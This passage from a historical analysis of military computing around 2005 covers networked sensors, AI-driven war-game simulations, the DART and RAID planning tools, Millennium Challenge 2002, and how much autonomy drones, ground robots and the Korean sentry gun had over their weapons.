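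The network could also multiply false tracks, such as those caused by radar echoes from land or waves. If ten ships each produced two false tracks an hour, every screen would show 20 an hour. The laboratory recognised that a rate tolerable on one ship was often too high for a network, and added processing to filter out the false tracks.

Leaving units off the network was also dangerous. The Patriot batteries of 2003 might have recognised returning jets as friendly if they had shared a wider air picture.

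### What was in service by 2005

In 1998, software problems aboard two cruisers delayed the decision on full production of CEC, an auditor told Route Fifty (*Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge*, 1998). The Pentagon approved full production of the ship version in April 2002. The following year, the Pentagon's operational testers judged CEC effective in DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, but they saw no evidence that the Navy would soon show it had fixed most of the problems in connecting CEC to other systems.

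In its report for 2004, DOT&E found that CEC's tracking data were generally excellent, but that older data links degraded the picture on operators' screens. DOT&E wrote in its next report that most of the faults from that year's tests "appear corrected", but in 2006 it still listed uncorrected faults in the version for aircraft.

On land, much of the promised network was still only a plan.

| System | State in 2005 |
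|---|---|
| CEC on ships | In service and in full production |
| CEC on radar aircraft | In limited production |
| Blue Force Tracking | In service; used in Iraq in 2003 |
| Land Warrior | In testing |
| Joint Tactical Radio System, which was to carry the Army's new mesh network | In development |
| Future Combat Systems | In development |

Future Combat Systems, the Army's most ambitious programme, began development in 2003 and was to provide a family of armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors joined by one network. The vehicles were to be fairly light because their crews would know where the enemy was and could avoid or destroy it first. If the network had failed, soldiers would have had less information while riding in less heavily armoured vehicles.

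The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned repeatedly that the Army was building the vehicles before it knew whether the network would work. In 2005 it reported that the new vehicle radio had trouble meeting its limits on size, weight and power, and that the Pentagon had already halted part of the work. By March 2008 only two of the programme's 44 critical technologies had reached the level of maturity that the auditors thought all of them should have had at the start. The software estimate had nearly tripled, to about 95 million lines of code.

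Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009. Given the experience of Iraq and Afghanistan, he doubted that better information could make up for thinner armour. The Pentagon ended the whole programme that June. The Lexington Institute's 2010 commentary *The Twilight Of Network-Centric Warfare* emphasised money more, and argued that big networking projects were easy to cancel because they had no firm political supporters.

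### Did networks make forces more effective?

Advocates relied heavily on an Army experiment of November 1997 with a digitally equipped division. Costanza reports that the division cut its planning time from 72 hours to 12 and the time it took to handle requests for artillery fire from three minutes to 30 seconds. The division destroyed twice as many enemy systems in half the time, over three times the area, with 25% less combat power. Platoon leaders said they spent less time keeping track of friendly units and more on the fight.

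These are large effects. The faster requests for fire are easy to attribute to digital messages, but the other results are harder to interpret. The experiment also tested a new division design, so the network was not the only change. The figures come largely from the Pentagon and from a book by leading advocates of network-centric warfare, and an exercise can't fully reproduce an enemy who attacks the network.

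*Cebrowski Sketches the Face of Transformation* (Stone, 2003) reports that after the invasion of Iraq, Cebrowski, who by then ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, cited the speed of planning, decisions and movement there and in Afghanistan as evidence for network-centric warfare. His foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* again pointed to both wars. American forces did reach Baghdad in about three weeks, and many officers praised Blue Force Tracking, which helped units find each other in dust and darkness. But the Iraqi army was weak and had no control of the air, so a less networked force might have won almost as quickly.

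Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry, was a persistent problem. Advocates liked to quote Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's power grows with the square of its number of members. In Costanza's example, a fifth member raises the value of a four-member network from 16 to 25. The law is based on the number of possible connections and does not account for the capacity they share. A message that takes three hops instead of two, as in the mesh example, needs 50% more transmissions. In 2000 the engineers Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar showed that in a large radio network whose members send to one another at random, each member's share of the capacity shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of members. Quadrupling the number of radios therefore cuts each one's share to half or less.

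More data could also slow a headquarters down. Adams borrowed the term "information pathology" from the historian Martin van Creveld for a cycle in which complexity creates specialists, the specialists demand more information, and new offices arise to supply it. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* later argued that the search for a perfect picture slowed headquarters because large staffs needed time to sort out contradictory reports. An appendix to the Congressional Research Service's *Network Centric Operations* (2007) was devoted to possible "perverse consequences" of dependence on data.

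In the best-known case from Iraq, a commander had too little information. On 2 April 2003 an American battalion of about 1,000 soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates. David Talbot, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, reported the following year that Marcone had received almost no intelligence about the Iraqis defending it. That night he received a report that one Iraqi brigade was approaching, but three attacked. His battalion won with tanks, artillery and air support. Headquarters in the rear had much better information, but the main system for sending large files forward used relays that had to stand still, and the advancing columns rarely stopped. Talbot also reported three cases in which Iraqis attacked American vehicles that had stopped to receive data about the enemy.

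The Army's shared map was weakest at showing enemy forces. Friendly vehicles transmitted their positions automatically, but an enemy appeared only after someone had detected it, entered it and got the report through, so a crew could not tell from an empty area of the map whether the ground was clear.

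## What did simulations and AI planners contribute?

A commander who sees an empty area on a digital map still has to guess what the enemy is doing there. Staff officers normally make such guesses and rehearse them in war games, and by the early 2000s software helped them do both. It controlled the pilots, soldiers and crowds in simulated battles, checked whether an army could reach a war on time and, in one research programme, predicted the enemy's next moves. Scientists also simulated the weapons themselves, and Kurzweil counted these simulations as military AI in his 2005 list.

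### Pilots made of rules

Large exercises need many players. Keeping 50 simulated aircraft in the air for 48 hours would take 300 eight-hour shifts if a person flew each one. TacAir-Soar, a program that university researchers began in 1992, was meant to replace most of these people. Jones, Laird and colleagues describe it in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999) as a rule-based system that could carry out most of the missions the US military flew in fixed-wing aircraft.

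The program had more than 5,000 rules. It ran on Soar, a general architecture for building intelligent programs. Soar works in short cycles. In each cycle, the computer updates its picture of the situation, and every rule whose conditions are met takes effect. Some rules propose actions, while others rank the proposals, and the computer picks one. If it can't carry out the chosen action directly, it sets up a smaller goal and repeats the process for that goal.

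Suppose a simulated fighter is on patrol and its radar detects a hostile aircraft. One rule proposes continuing the patrol and another proposes intercepting. A third ranks interception higher because the aircraft has come within a set distance and the rules of engagement allow an attack. The fighter must get into missile range to intercept, so the computer makes that its next goal and selects a turn. Once in range, it selects a missile, steers to a firing position and launches. If the target turns away, the conditions change and the computer may drop the attack.

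The program's biggest test was the Synthetic Theater of War exercise in 1997, which ran continuously for 48 hours. TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft, more than 700 sorties. People wrote the overall mission plan and could send a simulated pilot new orders in flight, but they didn't have to fly the aircraft themselves.

The program was AI by the standards of the time, since it pursued goals and adapted to what other aircraft did. It was also a hand-written expert system and did not learn from the exercise. Jones and colleagues called the innovation "primarily a matter of scale and integration". The simulator gave the program its own aircraft's position and clean radar contacts, so its success is weak evidence that software could have flown a real fighter.

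### Simulated armies and their operators

Most simulated forces were only semi-automated. An operator told a unit where to go or what to attack, and the software moved the individual vehicles and worked out what each could see or hit. The US Joint Forces Command, which tested new ideas for all the services, used a program of this type called Joint Semi-Automated Forces (JSAF).

In the command's 2004 experiment Urban Resolve, intelligence analysts used simulated drones and ground sensors to follow an enemy force as it hid in a city. Ceranowicz and Torpey (2005) report in *Adapting to Urban Warfare* that ten operators controlled more than 1,000 enemy vehicles and soldiers, while one operator managed roughly 100,000 civilians.

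The civilians needed little attention because their behaviour was simple. The software gave each one a home, a workplace and a timetable. When it was time to eat, the software picked a nearby restaurant at random and planned a route there. The operator mostly stepped in to form a crowd or close off an area. The enemy force had to hide missiles, hold meetings and fortify buildings for a purpose that people supplied.

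Even driving was hard to automate in Urban Resolve, a JFCOM experiment set in a simulated Jakarta with 1.8 million buildings. Its software, JSAF, came from simulations of tank battles in open country. *Red Force Modeling in JFCOM Experiment Urban Resolve* (Haskell, Volkert and Dufault, 2004) describes heavy combat vehicles that spent much of their time dodging small civilian cars. The computers were so overloaded that several seconds could pass between updates to a vehicle's course, and some vehicles missed their turns and hit buildings.

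As a temporary fix, the programmers let enemy vehicles use the civilians' driving code. This code did not keep a unit together, so on long routes its vehicles could spread over several kilometres. When the first vehicle reached a junction, the software sent the whole unit on to the next leg, and the vehicles at the back left the road and cut across country. The programmers then had the software join the legs into one continuous route. The borrowed code also made enemy and civilian traffic look identical on the road, which made the enemy harder to find. Other choices made the enemy easier to find. The exercise controllers decided which tactics the enemy could use, and the sensors were ones the planners believed would be possible within a decade. A confusion matrix, like Gillen's for search munitions, set how often analysts would mistake one object for another. In Ceranowicz and Torpey's sample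 matrix, a truck has a 60% chance of being recognised as a truck and a 10% chance of being mistaken for an air-defence missile vehicle.

In one trial the enemy carried out 177 activities. The analysts fully detected 50% of them, partly detected 20% and missed 30%. This was a useful warning for any planner who expected future sensors to reveal nearly everything in a city, as advocates of lightly armoured vehicles tended to. But the exact percentages depended on the numbers in the matrix and the driving code, and nobody could yet check either against a real city with future sensors.

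The Army was building its own simulation, OneSAF, and planned to first release it in March 2006. *The Three Block War in OneSAF* (Surdu, Parsons and Tran, 2005) explains how its simulated crowds would behave. After an explosion, uninjured civilians close to it run away, while those farther off come to look and gather in the path of the ambulances. Users could set the crowd's initial attitude and how strongly it reacted to events, so what troops learned from the simulation would depend partly on a user's guess about how local people felt.

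The U.S. Army Space and Missile Defense Command's fact sheet *Space One Semi Automated Forces (OneSAF) Co-development Lab* claims that OneSAF could represent "fully automated" American battalions and enemy brigades. This probably meant that the software would break a mission into tasks for smaller units, as Surdu and colleagues describe. A person still had to set up the scenario and give the force its mission.

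### Moving an army to the Gulf

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) is probably the most famous military AI program of the 1990s. It helped planners at the US Transportation Command move troops and equipment for the Gulf War. A deployment plan lists every unit, its cargo, where it starts and when it must arrive. DART let planners edit this list on screen and quickly check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything on it.

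Suppose planners have to move a unit with 6,000 tonnes of equipment, using 20 aircraft that each carry 30 tonnes and make a round trip every two days. The aircraft deliver 300 tonnes a day, so the move takes 20 days. If the unit's commander wants it there in 15, the planners have to find seven more aircraft or leave 1,500 tonnes behind. A real plan had tens of thousands of items that had to share the same ports and runways, and changing one could delay many others. DART reportedly let planners do in hours what had once taken weeks.

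Hedberg (2002) calls DART an AI legend and attributes the best-known claim about it to Victor Reis, the director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Reis said that within a few months DART had paid back all of the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. A Commerce Department report made a larger claim, that DART had repaid everything the US government had spent on AI research over 30 years. Neither claim comes with a calculation, and Reis had an interest in showing that the research was worthwhile because his agency had paid for it.

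DART also came too late to help with most of the original build-up. According to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, an encyclopedia article, developers built the working prototype in eight weeks and delivered it at the onset of Desert Storm, in January 1991, when more than 400,000 American troops were already in the region. DART could still have saved a good deal on later movements, especially those of units and supplies from Europe. To estimate the saving, we would need to know how long the same movements would have taken without it.

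It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI. A fast simulation and an easily edited plan would have greatly improved the old process even without it. DART showed whether a plan was feasible and helped people repair it, but officers decided which units to send, much as they later chose the targets when using strike-planning software.

### Predicting the enemy's next move

DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making programme (RAID) ran from 2004 to 2008. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the programme's software, which estimated an enemy's goals, positions and likely moves during a city battle and suggested responses.

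RAID used an approximate form of game theory, which assumes that each side considers the other's choice when making its own. Simple forecasting assumes only that the enemy will continue what he is doing or repeat what he did last time. Suppose an American patrol (Blue) can take a northern or a southern street, and the enemy (Red) can ambush only one of them. The table gives invented figures for expected American casualties.

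| | Red waits in the north | Red waits in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue goes north | 8 | 1 |
| Blue goes south | 2 | 4 |

An ambush in the north would be the deadliest, so it might seem the obvious prediction. But if Red always waited there, Blue would go south and expect only 2 casualties. If Red always waited in the south, Blue would go north and expect 1. Red does best by being unpredictable in the right proportion. Let *q* be the chance that Red waits in the north. Blue can't exploit the choice if both streets have the same expected casualties:

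8*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*).

This gives *q* = 1/3, with about 3.3 expected casualties on either street. The ambush is therefore predicted to be twice as likely in the south, although one in the north would be worse.

Real battles are too large to solve by checking every combination of moves. Ten fighters with five possible moves each have nearly 10 million combinations for a single step, even before counting the other side's moves. RAID's developers narrowed the search with linguistic geometry, a method with roots in computer chess. It starts from a goal, such as reaching a building, finds paths to it, and then adds only the paths that could help or block the movement. Another part of the software looked for deception, such as a visible group of fighters that might be there to distract from a hidden one.

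The developers tested RAID in two experiments in 2005 to see whether it could predict and advise as accurately and effectively as an experienced staff of four. People commanded the forces in simulated urban battles. Ownby and Kott described the results as encouraging. By 2008, *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind*, a blog post about the programme, had suggested that computers might predict an enemy better than people could.

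These comparisons were fairer than demonstrations without a human competitor. They also tested a useful ability, since a small unit in combat may have no staff to spare for making estimates. But Kott managed the programme, so the evaluation was not independent. The battles also took place in a simulator whose rules the developers could study. Real fighters may not have the priorities that the software assigns them. If the men in the example above want to protect a relative's house in the northern street, the calculation would be wrong about the ambush.

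*Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, a draft encyclopedia article, reports that by 2021 American military agencies had funded 18 later projects to study one of RAID's technologies. This suggests continued interest, but research contracts don't show that commanders relied on the predictions in combat. In the 2005 experiments, at least, a human commander could ignore every suggestion, which places RAID around level 4 of the ten-level scale.

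### Simulating nuclear weapons

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 but kept its weapons, so it needed other ways to check that they would still work as their parts aged. Its laboratories used old test data, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and very large computer simulations. In 2005 the world's fastest computer was at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, largely to run these simulations.

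Such a simulation divides an object into small cells and repeatedly applies equations for pressure, heat and motion to each one, in very short time steps. In a row of three cells at 100, 20 and 20 degrees, a simple rule for heat flow might add to the middle cell's temperature a quarter of the difference between it and each neighbour. The hot neighbour adds a quarter of 80, or 20 degrees, and the other adds nothing, so the middle cell rises to 40. A weapons code does this with far more complicated equations and many millions of cells. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions produces eight times as many and usually requires time steps half as long, so the amount of computation grows about sixteenfold.

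This is numerical physics, so the computer doesn't identify a target, choose among goals or predict what an opponent will do. With the right equations and enough cells, its results approach a single correct answer, whereas RAID had to estimate what a person would choose. The main human judgements are which equations to use and what to conclude from the results. The laboratory directors also had to give the government their own assessment of the weapons each year.

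Kurzweil was right that the nuclear simulations existed and mattered, but they are poor evidence that armed forces were handing decisions to machines. He probably included them because people often used "AI" for any impressive military computing. The results depended on assumptions, as in any simulation, but physicists could compare them with measurements from about a thousand earlier American nuclear tests, which is better data than war games usually have.

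### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a war game against a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. It involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and combined live and simulated forces, according to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024) puts the game's cost at $250 million. The aim was to test new ideas about fast operations and networked headquarters. General William Kernan, who led the command, promised reporters "free play" in which the enemy could win. An Army Times report, reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), quotes him and covers the dispute that followed.

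Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, or red, force. He expected the Americans to listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. Early in the game he struck first, with missiles and small boats, and the simulation calculated that he had sunk 16 American ships. The controllers restored the fleet and the game continued.

Van Riper's main complaint was that the controllers then ordered his side to switch on its air-defence radars, where the Americans could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. They also refused to let him use some of his weapons and tactics. He gave up command partway through, and told Army Times that the free-play game "simply became a scripted exercise". A memo from the red side, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), argues that limits on red's free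 play could affect the evaluation of the new concepts, though its author calls his assessments subjective.

Officials denied that they had fixed the result. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, the command's deputy, said Van Riper had been free to act in some parts of the exercise and constrained in others so that particular events could go ahead. *Millennium Challenge 2002*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Captain John Carman, a spokesman, said the game had properly validated the major concepts. The command planned to send recommendations based on the game to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command's own review accepted that the controllers had constrained free play to deliver an American victory.

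Restoring the ships was reasonable, because thousands of people had gathered for exercises that needed a fleet and would have learned very little if sent home after the first battle. Controllers may also restrict an enemy so that troops can practise a parachute landing, but the landing's success is then no evidence that it would have worked against an enemy free to shoot. Mayer's defence therefore explains the constraints but does not support Carman's claim that the game validated the concepts.

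Van Riper's victory doesn't prove much by itself. It was one battle, and a simulation of a massed missile attack can be very sensitive to a single number. Suppose red fires 150 missiles and the designers assume that the fleet can stop 100. Fifty get through, perhaps enough to sink most of the ships. If the designers instead assume that the fleet can stop 160, none get through and the same attack fails. Before drawing a conclusion about real fleets, someone would have to find out which assumption was closer to the truth, preferably with live tests. Still, the attack exposed a possible weakness that was worth investigating further.

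OODA Loop later reported that Van Riper wanted the command to explain publicly how the game had influenced its belief in "effects-based operations", a style of planning that aims to change an enemy's behaviour and not only to cause destruction. Outsiders had little information about the game. The National Security Archive says that one of its researchers requested the official review in 2013 and that the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

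### How people relied on the results

None of these programs could fire a weapon, and people usually had far more time to question their output than a Patriot crew had to question a track. Armed forces delegated to them part of the work of predicting whether a division could arrive by a given date, where an ambush was likely, or how much of an enemy force sensors would find.

Such expectations are easier to correct in logistics than in war games. If DART had given too early an arrival date for a ship, planners would have learned of the error when the ship was late. In a war game, a faulty assumption about missiles or crowds might go uncorrected for years because the battle never happened. Meanwhile, it could influence what the services bought and what habits their soldiers learned, even if nobody delegated a decision to the software. In Millennium Challenge, people made the most important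 choices, including the limits on the red force, but a later reader of the results could easily have mistaken those choices for a finding of the simulation.

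## How much did drones and ground robots decide for themselves?

In the 1997 exercise, TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots selected and launched missiles by following rules. The real drones and ground robots of the next ten years did much less with weapons on their own. A Predator drone's crew flew it from a distance, and it couldn't fire until one of them gave the command, though it looks more like a machine that fights by itself than a Patriot battery does because nobody is aboard.

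For each machine, it helps to ask separately who kept it moving, who chose its route and who released any weapon.

| Machine | Flying or driving | Route | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, an armed American drone | A remote pilot, with an autopilot | The crew, during the flight | The pilot fired each missile |
| Global Hawk, an American reconnaissance drone | The aircraft | Planners, before the flight; operators could change it | It carried no weapons |
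| X-45A, an experimental American combat drone | The aircraft | Planners; the aircraft could revise it within limits | An operator approved each release, in tests only |
| SWORDS, an armed American ground robot | A soldier, by remote control | The soldier | The soldier fired |
| SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun | It stayed in one place | None | An operator, according to the manufacturer; some reports describe an automatic mode |

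### Predator and Global Hawk

The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that can circle over an area for most of a day. In the mid-2000s, its pilot and sensor operator often sat in Nevada and controlled it by satellite. The satellite delay made landing risky, so a second crew near the runway usually handled take-offs and landings by direct radio. An autopilot could hold a height and heading or fly the aircraft between stored points.

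The US Air Force armed the Predator drone with Hellfire missiles in 2001. In an attack, the sensor operator held a laser spot on the target, the pilot fired, and the missile steered itself towards the reflected light. The drone's software didn't propose targets or recommend shots, so the choice of target was at or close to level 1 on the ten-level scale of automation.

Global Hawk is a large jet drone that photographs the ground from about 18 kilometres up. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) describes it as able to operate without a pilot's help from take-off until it stops after landing. Its operators have no joystick and send it changes by keyboard and mouse. In 1988 DARPA had already flown a high-altitude drone called Condor that followed a program for the whole flight and could choose an alternate runway.

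People still wrote Global Hawk's route and its instructions for emergencies, and the aircraft carried out any mistakes in them. In December 1999 one landed safely in California, then sped up as it taxied and ran off the pavement, because its mission plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots. A pilot on board would have ignored that number. The roadmap predicted that software would reduce accidents. Engineers can correct a software fault once for the whole fleet, but every aircraft has the fault until someone finds it.

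Global Hawk, the drone that flew most independently, was unarmed, but Predator, which was used to kill people, needed a crew for nearly everything. This was still true when Palmer (2010), an Air Force major, wrote in *Autonomous UAS* that Global Hawk conducted surveillance autonomously but that strikes by Predator and its larger successor, Reaper, required a person in the loop.

### The X-45 and J-UCAS

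The X-45A came closest to combining independent flight with weapons. Boeing built two of these small jets for DARPA and the Air Force, and the first flew in May 2002. In April 2004, one dropped an inert guided bomb on a truck at a test range. Planners had loaded the truck's coordinates in advance, and an operator on the ground authorised the release.

In a February 2005 test, two X-45As patrolled together until a simulated air-defence site appeared. Their software compared the aircraft's positions, fuel and weapons and chose which one should attack. An operator approved the plan, and one aircraft carried out a simulated strike. This was management by consent, or level 5. The operator could refuse the attack, but had to rely on what the aircraft reported about the site to judge the plan.

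By then DARPA had merged the project with a similar naval one to form the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme (J-UCAS). According to the roadmap, J-UCAS aircraft would cooperate on decisions such as how to allocate weapons, and would combine a whole squadron's data into one assessment of the situation. The Pentagon ended J-UCAS in early 2006, before the larger aircraft planned for it had flown. The X-45A tests showed that software could coordinate an attack, but because the organisers had supplied the targets, the tests revealed little about whether the software could find and identify real ones.

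### SWORDS in Iraq

Most military robots on the ground were unarmed, and soldiers used many of them to inspect and destroy roadside bombs. A photograph caption in *The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008), an article by a British robotics professor who wanted international rules, puts the number of ground robots in Iraq at over 4,000. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a study of the ethics and risks, cites news reports that American robots in Iraq and Afghanistan had neutralised 10,000 bombs by 2007.

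SWORDS was a bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun, about a metre tall. It could drive towards a point by satellite navigation, but a soldier at a safe distance fired the gun, according to Lin and colleagues. In 2007 the Army sent three to Iraq, where they made up fewer than one in a thousand of the robots. Strange Horizons, an online magazine, reported that each cost $230,000, that none was ever allowed to fire, and that the programme lost its funding almost as soon as they arrived.

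In April 2008 some journalists reported that SWORDS robots had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later reports denied this but acknowledged malfunctions during earlier development and testing. That December, Lin and colleagues thought the full story had not yet come out. If a gun did move by itself, the most likely cause is a fault in the wiring, radio or control software, because SWORDS had no program for choosing targets. A person in the loop can stop a bad decision only if the machine obeys commands.

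### Could the Korean sentry gun fire by itself?

The SGR-A1, a sentry robot that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea, is a harder case. South Korea's Commerce Ministry unveiled it in 2006. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported that it could fire a machine gun or rubber bullets. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes software that distinguishes people from animals and other objects.

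*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) is the fullest review of the conflicting evidence on South Korea's sentry gun. It reports that the gun could detect a person about two miles away by day and one mile by night, issue a spoken warning, recognise raised hands as surrender, and shoot up to 800 metres. The border zone is closed to civilians, so the gun did not have to tell them from soldiers, and the engineers programmed it to treat anyone there as an enemy.

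The claim that the robot could also fire without permission rests partly on a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team, that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision. This inference depends heavily on one word, and an engineer who had made human approval compulsory might have said the same. Velez-Green also lists a university report for the US Navy, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations. Some of these sources may have repeated one another, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems.

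Samsung denied the claim. It told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesperson said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Samsung Techwin's brochure, *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems*, lists automatic tracking but describes the weapon as an option that an operator controls remotely. Human Rights Watch, which had no reason to protect the company, said in a photo caption that the gun can fire if a human grants the command. TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reported Samsung's position too, but added that experts thought an operator could hack the robot to let it make lethal decisions.

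Velez-Green argues that bad publicity about killer robots would have kept both Samsung and the government from admitting to an automatic mode. If he is right, their denials are weak evidence against one, but that doesn't strengthen the original claim, and he concludes that we can't be sure either way. The gun almost certainly detected and tracked people automatically. An automatic firing mode would have been a fairly small technical step from there, but nobody outside the project has confirmed one.

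It's also unclear how often South Korea would have needed the gun to fire without an operator. Someone running at 5 metres a second would take about 8 minutes to come within the gun's range from two miles away, and nearly 3 minutes from one mile away at night. Hills and trees would shorten the warning, but an operator would often have far longer to decide than a Patriot crew. Velez-Green's better examples of when the gun might need to fire by itself are a sniper who could escape within moments and attackers who cross at many places along the 250-kilometre border. He accepts that if the gun targeted the wrong people, an operator probably couldn't switch it off until it had fired its first shots.

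### Two races across the desert

SWORDS needed a driver partly because vehicles were still poor at driving themselves over rough ground. DARPA tried to improve this with two races, the Grand Challenges, in which vehicles had to cross the desert with nobody aboard and no remote control.

The DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles held on 13 March 2004, had a 229-kilometre course and a $1 million prize. Fifteen teams qualified and none finished. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, got farthest, covering 11.9 kilometres, about 5% of the course, before it ran off the edge of a hairpin bend and got stuck.

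On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles started a 212-kilometre course and five finished it. All but one of the 23 got farther than Sandstorm had the year before.

| Vehicle | Team | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley | Stanford University | 6 h 54 min |
| Sandstorm | Carnegie Mellon University | 7 h 5 min |
| H1ghlander | Carnegie Mellon University | 7 h 14 min |
| Kat-5 | Gray Insurance Company | 7 h 30 min |
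| TerraMax | Oshkosh Truck | 12 h 51 min, over the 10-hour limit |

Stanley averaged about 31 kilometres an hour and won $2 million. H1ghlander led for much of the race until its engine lost power, so the finishing order didn't depend on software alone.

The most important change was in how the vehicles interpreted their sensor data. Stanley's laser scanners measured the height of the ground ahead, and its software looked for sudden steps. But a vehicle pitches as it drives over bumps, and if the computer's estimate of the tilt is off by half a degree, its estimate of the ground's height 20 metres ahead is off by about 17 centimetres. When the software compares that height with an earlier measurement, flat ground looks like a rock. Stanford's team programmed the software to allow for this growing error, and tuned it with data from a person driving the car. Any ground the person had driven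 over was evidently safe, so the software could learn which readings to ignore. In the team's tests, false obstacles fell from about one reading in eight to well below one in a thousand.

Stanley's lasers were reliable only to about 25 metres, too short a range for high speeds, so the car also used a camera. The software took a patch of ground that the laser data showed was smooth, learned its colour and texture, and looked for the same surface farther ahead. If the road seemed to continue, the car could drive faster. This kept working as the light and the road surface changed, because the software kept learning from new patches. Teams also had another 18 months to test their vehicles, which probably mattered as much as any single technique.

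The vehicles in DARPA's 2005 race made few decisions about where to go. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of closely spaced map points, with a width and speed limit for each stretch. The software had to keep the vehicle in that corridor and avoid obstacles, but it didn't have to deal with traffic, pedestrians or an enemy. The race was good evidence that a computer could drive a desert track, but it didn't test whether a computer could tell a combatant from a civilian.

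### What Congress and the Pentagon planned

DARPA held the races partly because of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, in which Congress set two goals. A third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues call these "mandates", but the act calls them goals. It also refers to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a fleet of remotely piloted bombers would have met the aircraft goal.

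The Pentagon's planners were more interested in autonomy. The Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) listed Predator as operational and Global Hawk as still in development. The roadmap and its 2005 successor measured drones on a scale of ten "autonomous control levels". A remotely guided aircraft is at level 1. At level 2 it monitors its own condition, at level 3 it adapts to failures and weather, and at level 4 it replans its route. Levels 5 to 10 involve groups of aircraft, from simple coordination to fully autonomous swarms. The 2005 chart puts Predator at about level 2, and the text puts Global Hawk at almost level 3. J-UCAS was to demonstrate at least level 6.

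None of the ten labels mentions weapons or targets. Global Hawk, which can't attack anything, outranks Predator. Harpy, the Israeli drone that chose which radar to destroy, would presumably have scored no higher than 4 because it worked alone. The scale suits engineers who want to measure flight control and teamwork, but a rating such as level 6 doesn't show how far a drone controlled its own weapons.

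The 2005 roadmap also forecast when technologies would be ready. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* described some of the expected aircraft as "near-sentient robots" that could carry cargo, bomb distant targets and fight other aircraft, but the results by 2015 were more modest.

| Plan | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | None in the publicly known fleet |
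| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | None in regular service |
| J-UCAS at level 6 or above | Naval version planned for 2015–20 | Cancelled in 2006 |
| Automatic recognition of large numbers of military vehicles | 2005–10 | Palmer still described target identification as the most daunting task in 2010 |
| Fully automated refuelling in flight | 2010–15 | A naval test aircraft, the X-47B, did it in 2015, but the Navy didn't put that aircraft into service |

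The land and air goals failed for different reasons. The Army depended heavily on Future Combat Systems, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. The services did buy many more drones than expected in 2000. By 2012 nearly a third of American military aircraft were unmanned, by the Congressional Research Service's count, but most were small scouts that a soldier could launch by hand. Predators and Reapers carried weapons, but a country with working air defences could have shot them down easily, so they couldn't replace deep-strike aircraft.

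The expected date for autonomous attack also moved later. Palmer reports that in a 2009 plan, the Air Force expected its doctrine to start covering "autonomous target engagement" between 2010 and 2015. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* says the plan ran to 2047 and included drones that would one day release weapons as wingmen for crewed aircraft.

### Why people kept control of the weapons

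The main benefit of drones was that no pilot could be killed or captured, and remote control already provided this without letting software choose a target. According to Palmer, NATO lost only two crewed aircraft over Kosovo in 1999 but 25 drones, partly because commanders sent the drones into areas too dangerous for pilots. Many people hardly noticed the lost drones.

A drone crew also usually had more time than an air-defence crew. A Predator crew could watch a house for hours, and an automatic trigger would have saved only seconds. Getting permission to fire took longer, because rules of engagement often required the crew to consult other officers about who was in the house and what harm an attack might do. According to the 2005 roadmap, the time spent on these consultations in Afghanistan and Iraq left Predators less available to follow moving targets. Software could have removed the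 delay only if commanders had trusted it to make those judgements.

Palmer thought existing technology could target fixed coordinates and enemy radar signals, and that imaging might identify tanks, but he considered it unrealistic to expect a drone to tell insurgents from civilians. Even the vehicle recognition that the roadmap predicted would have been little help against fighters in ordinary cars. Lewis reported in Flight International that the Air Force was considering a compromise, in which a larger Predator would find a target and then release a LOCAAS munition, whose own software would recognise the target.

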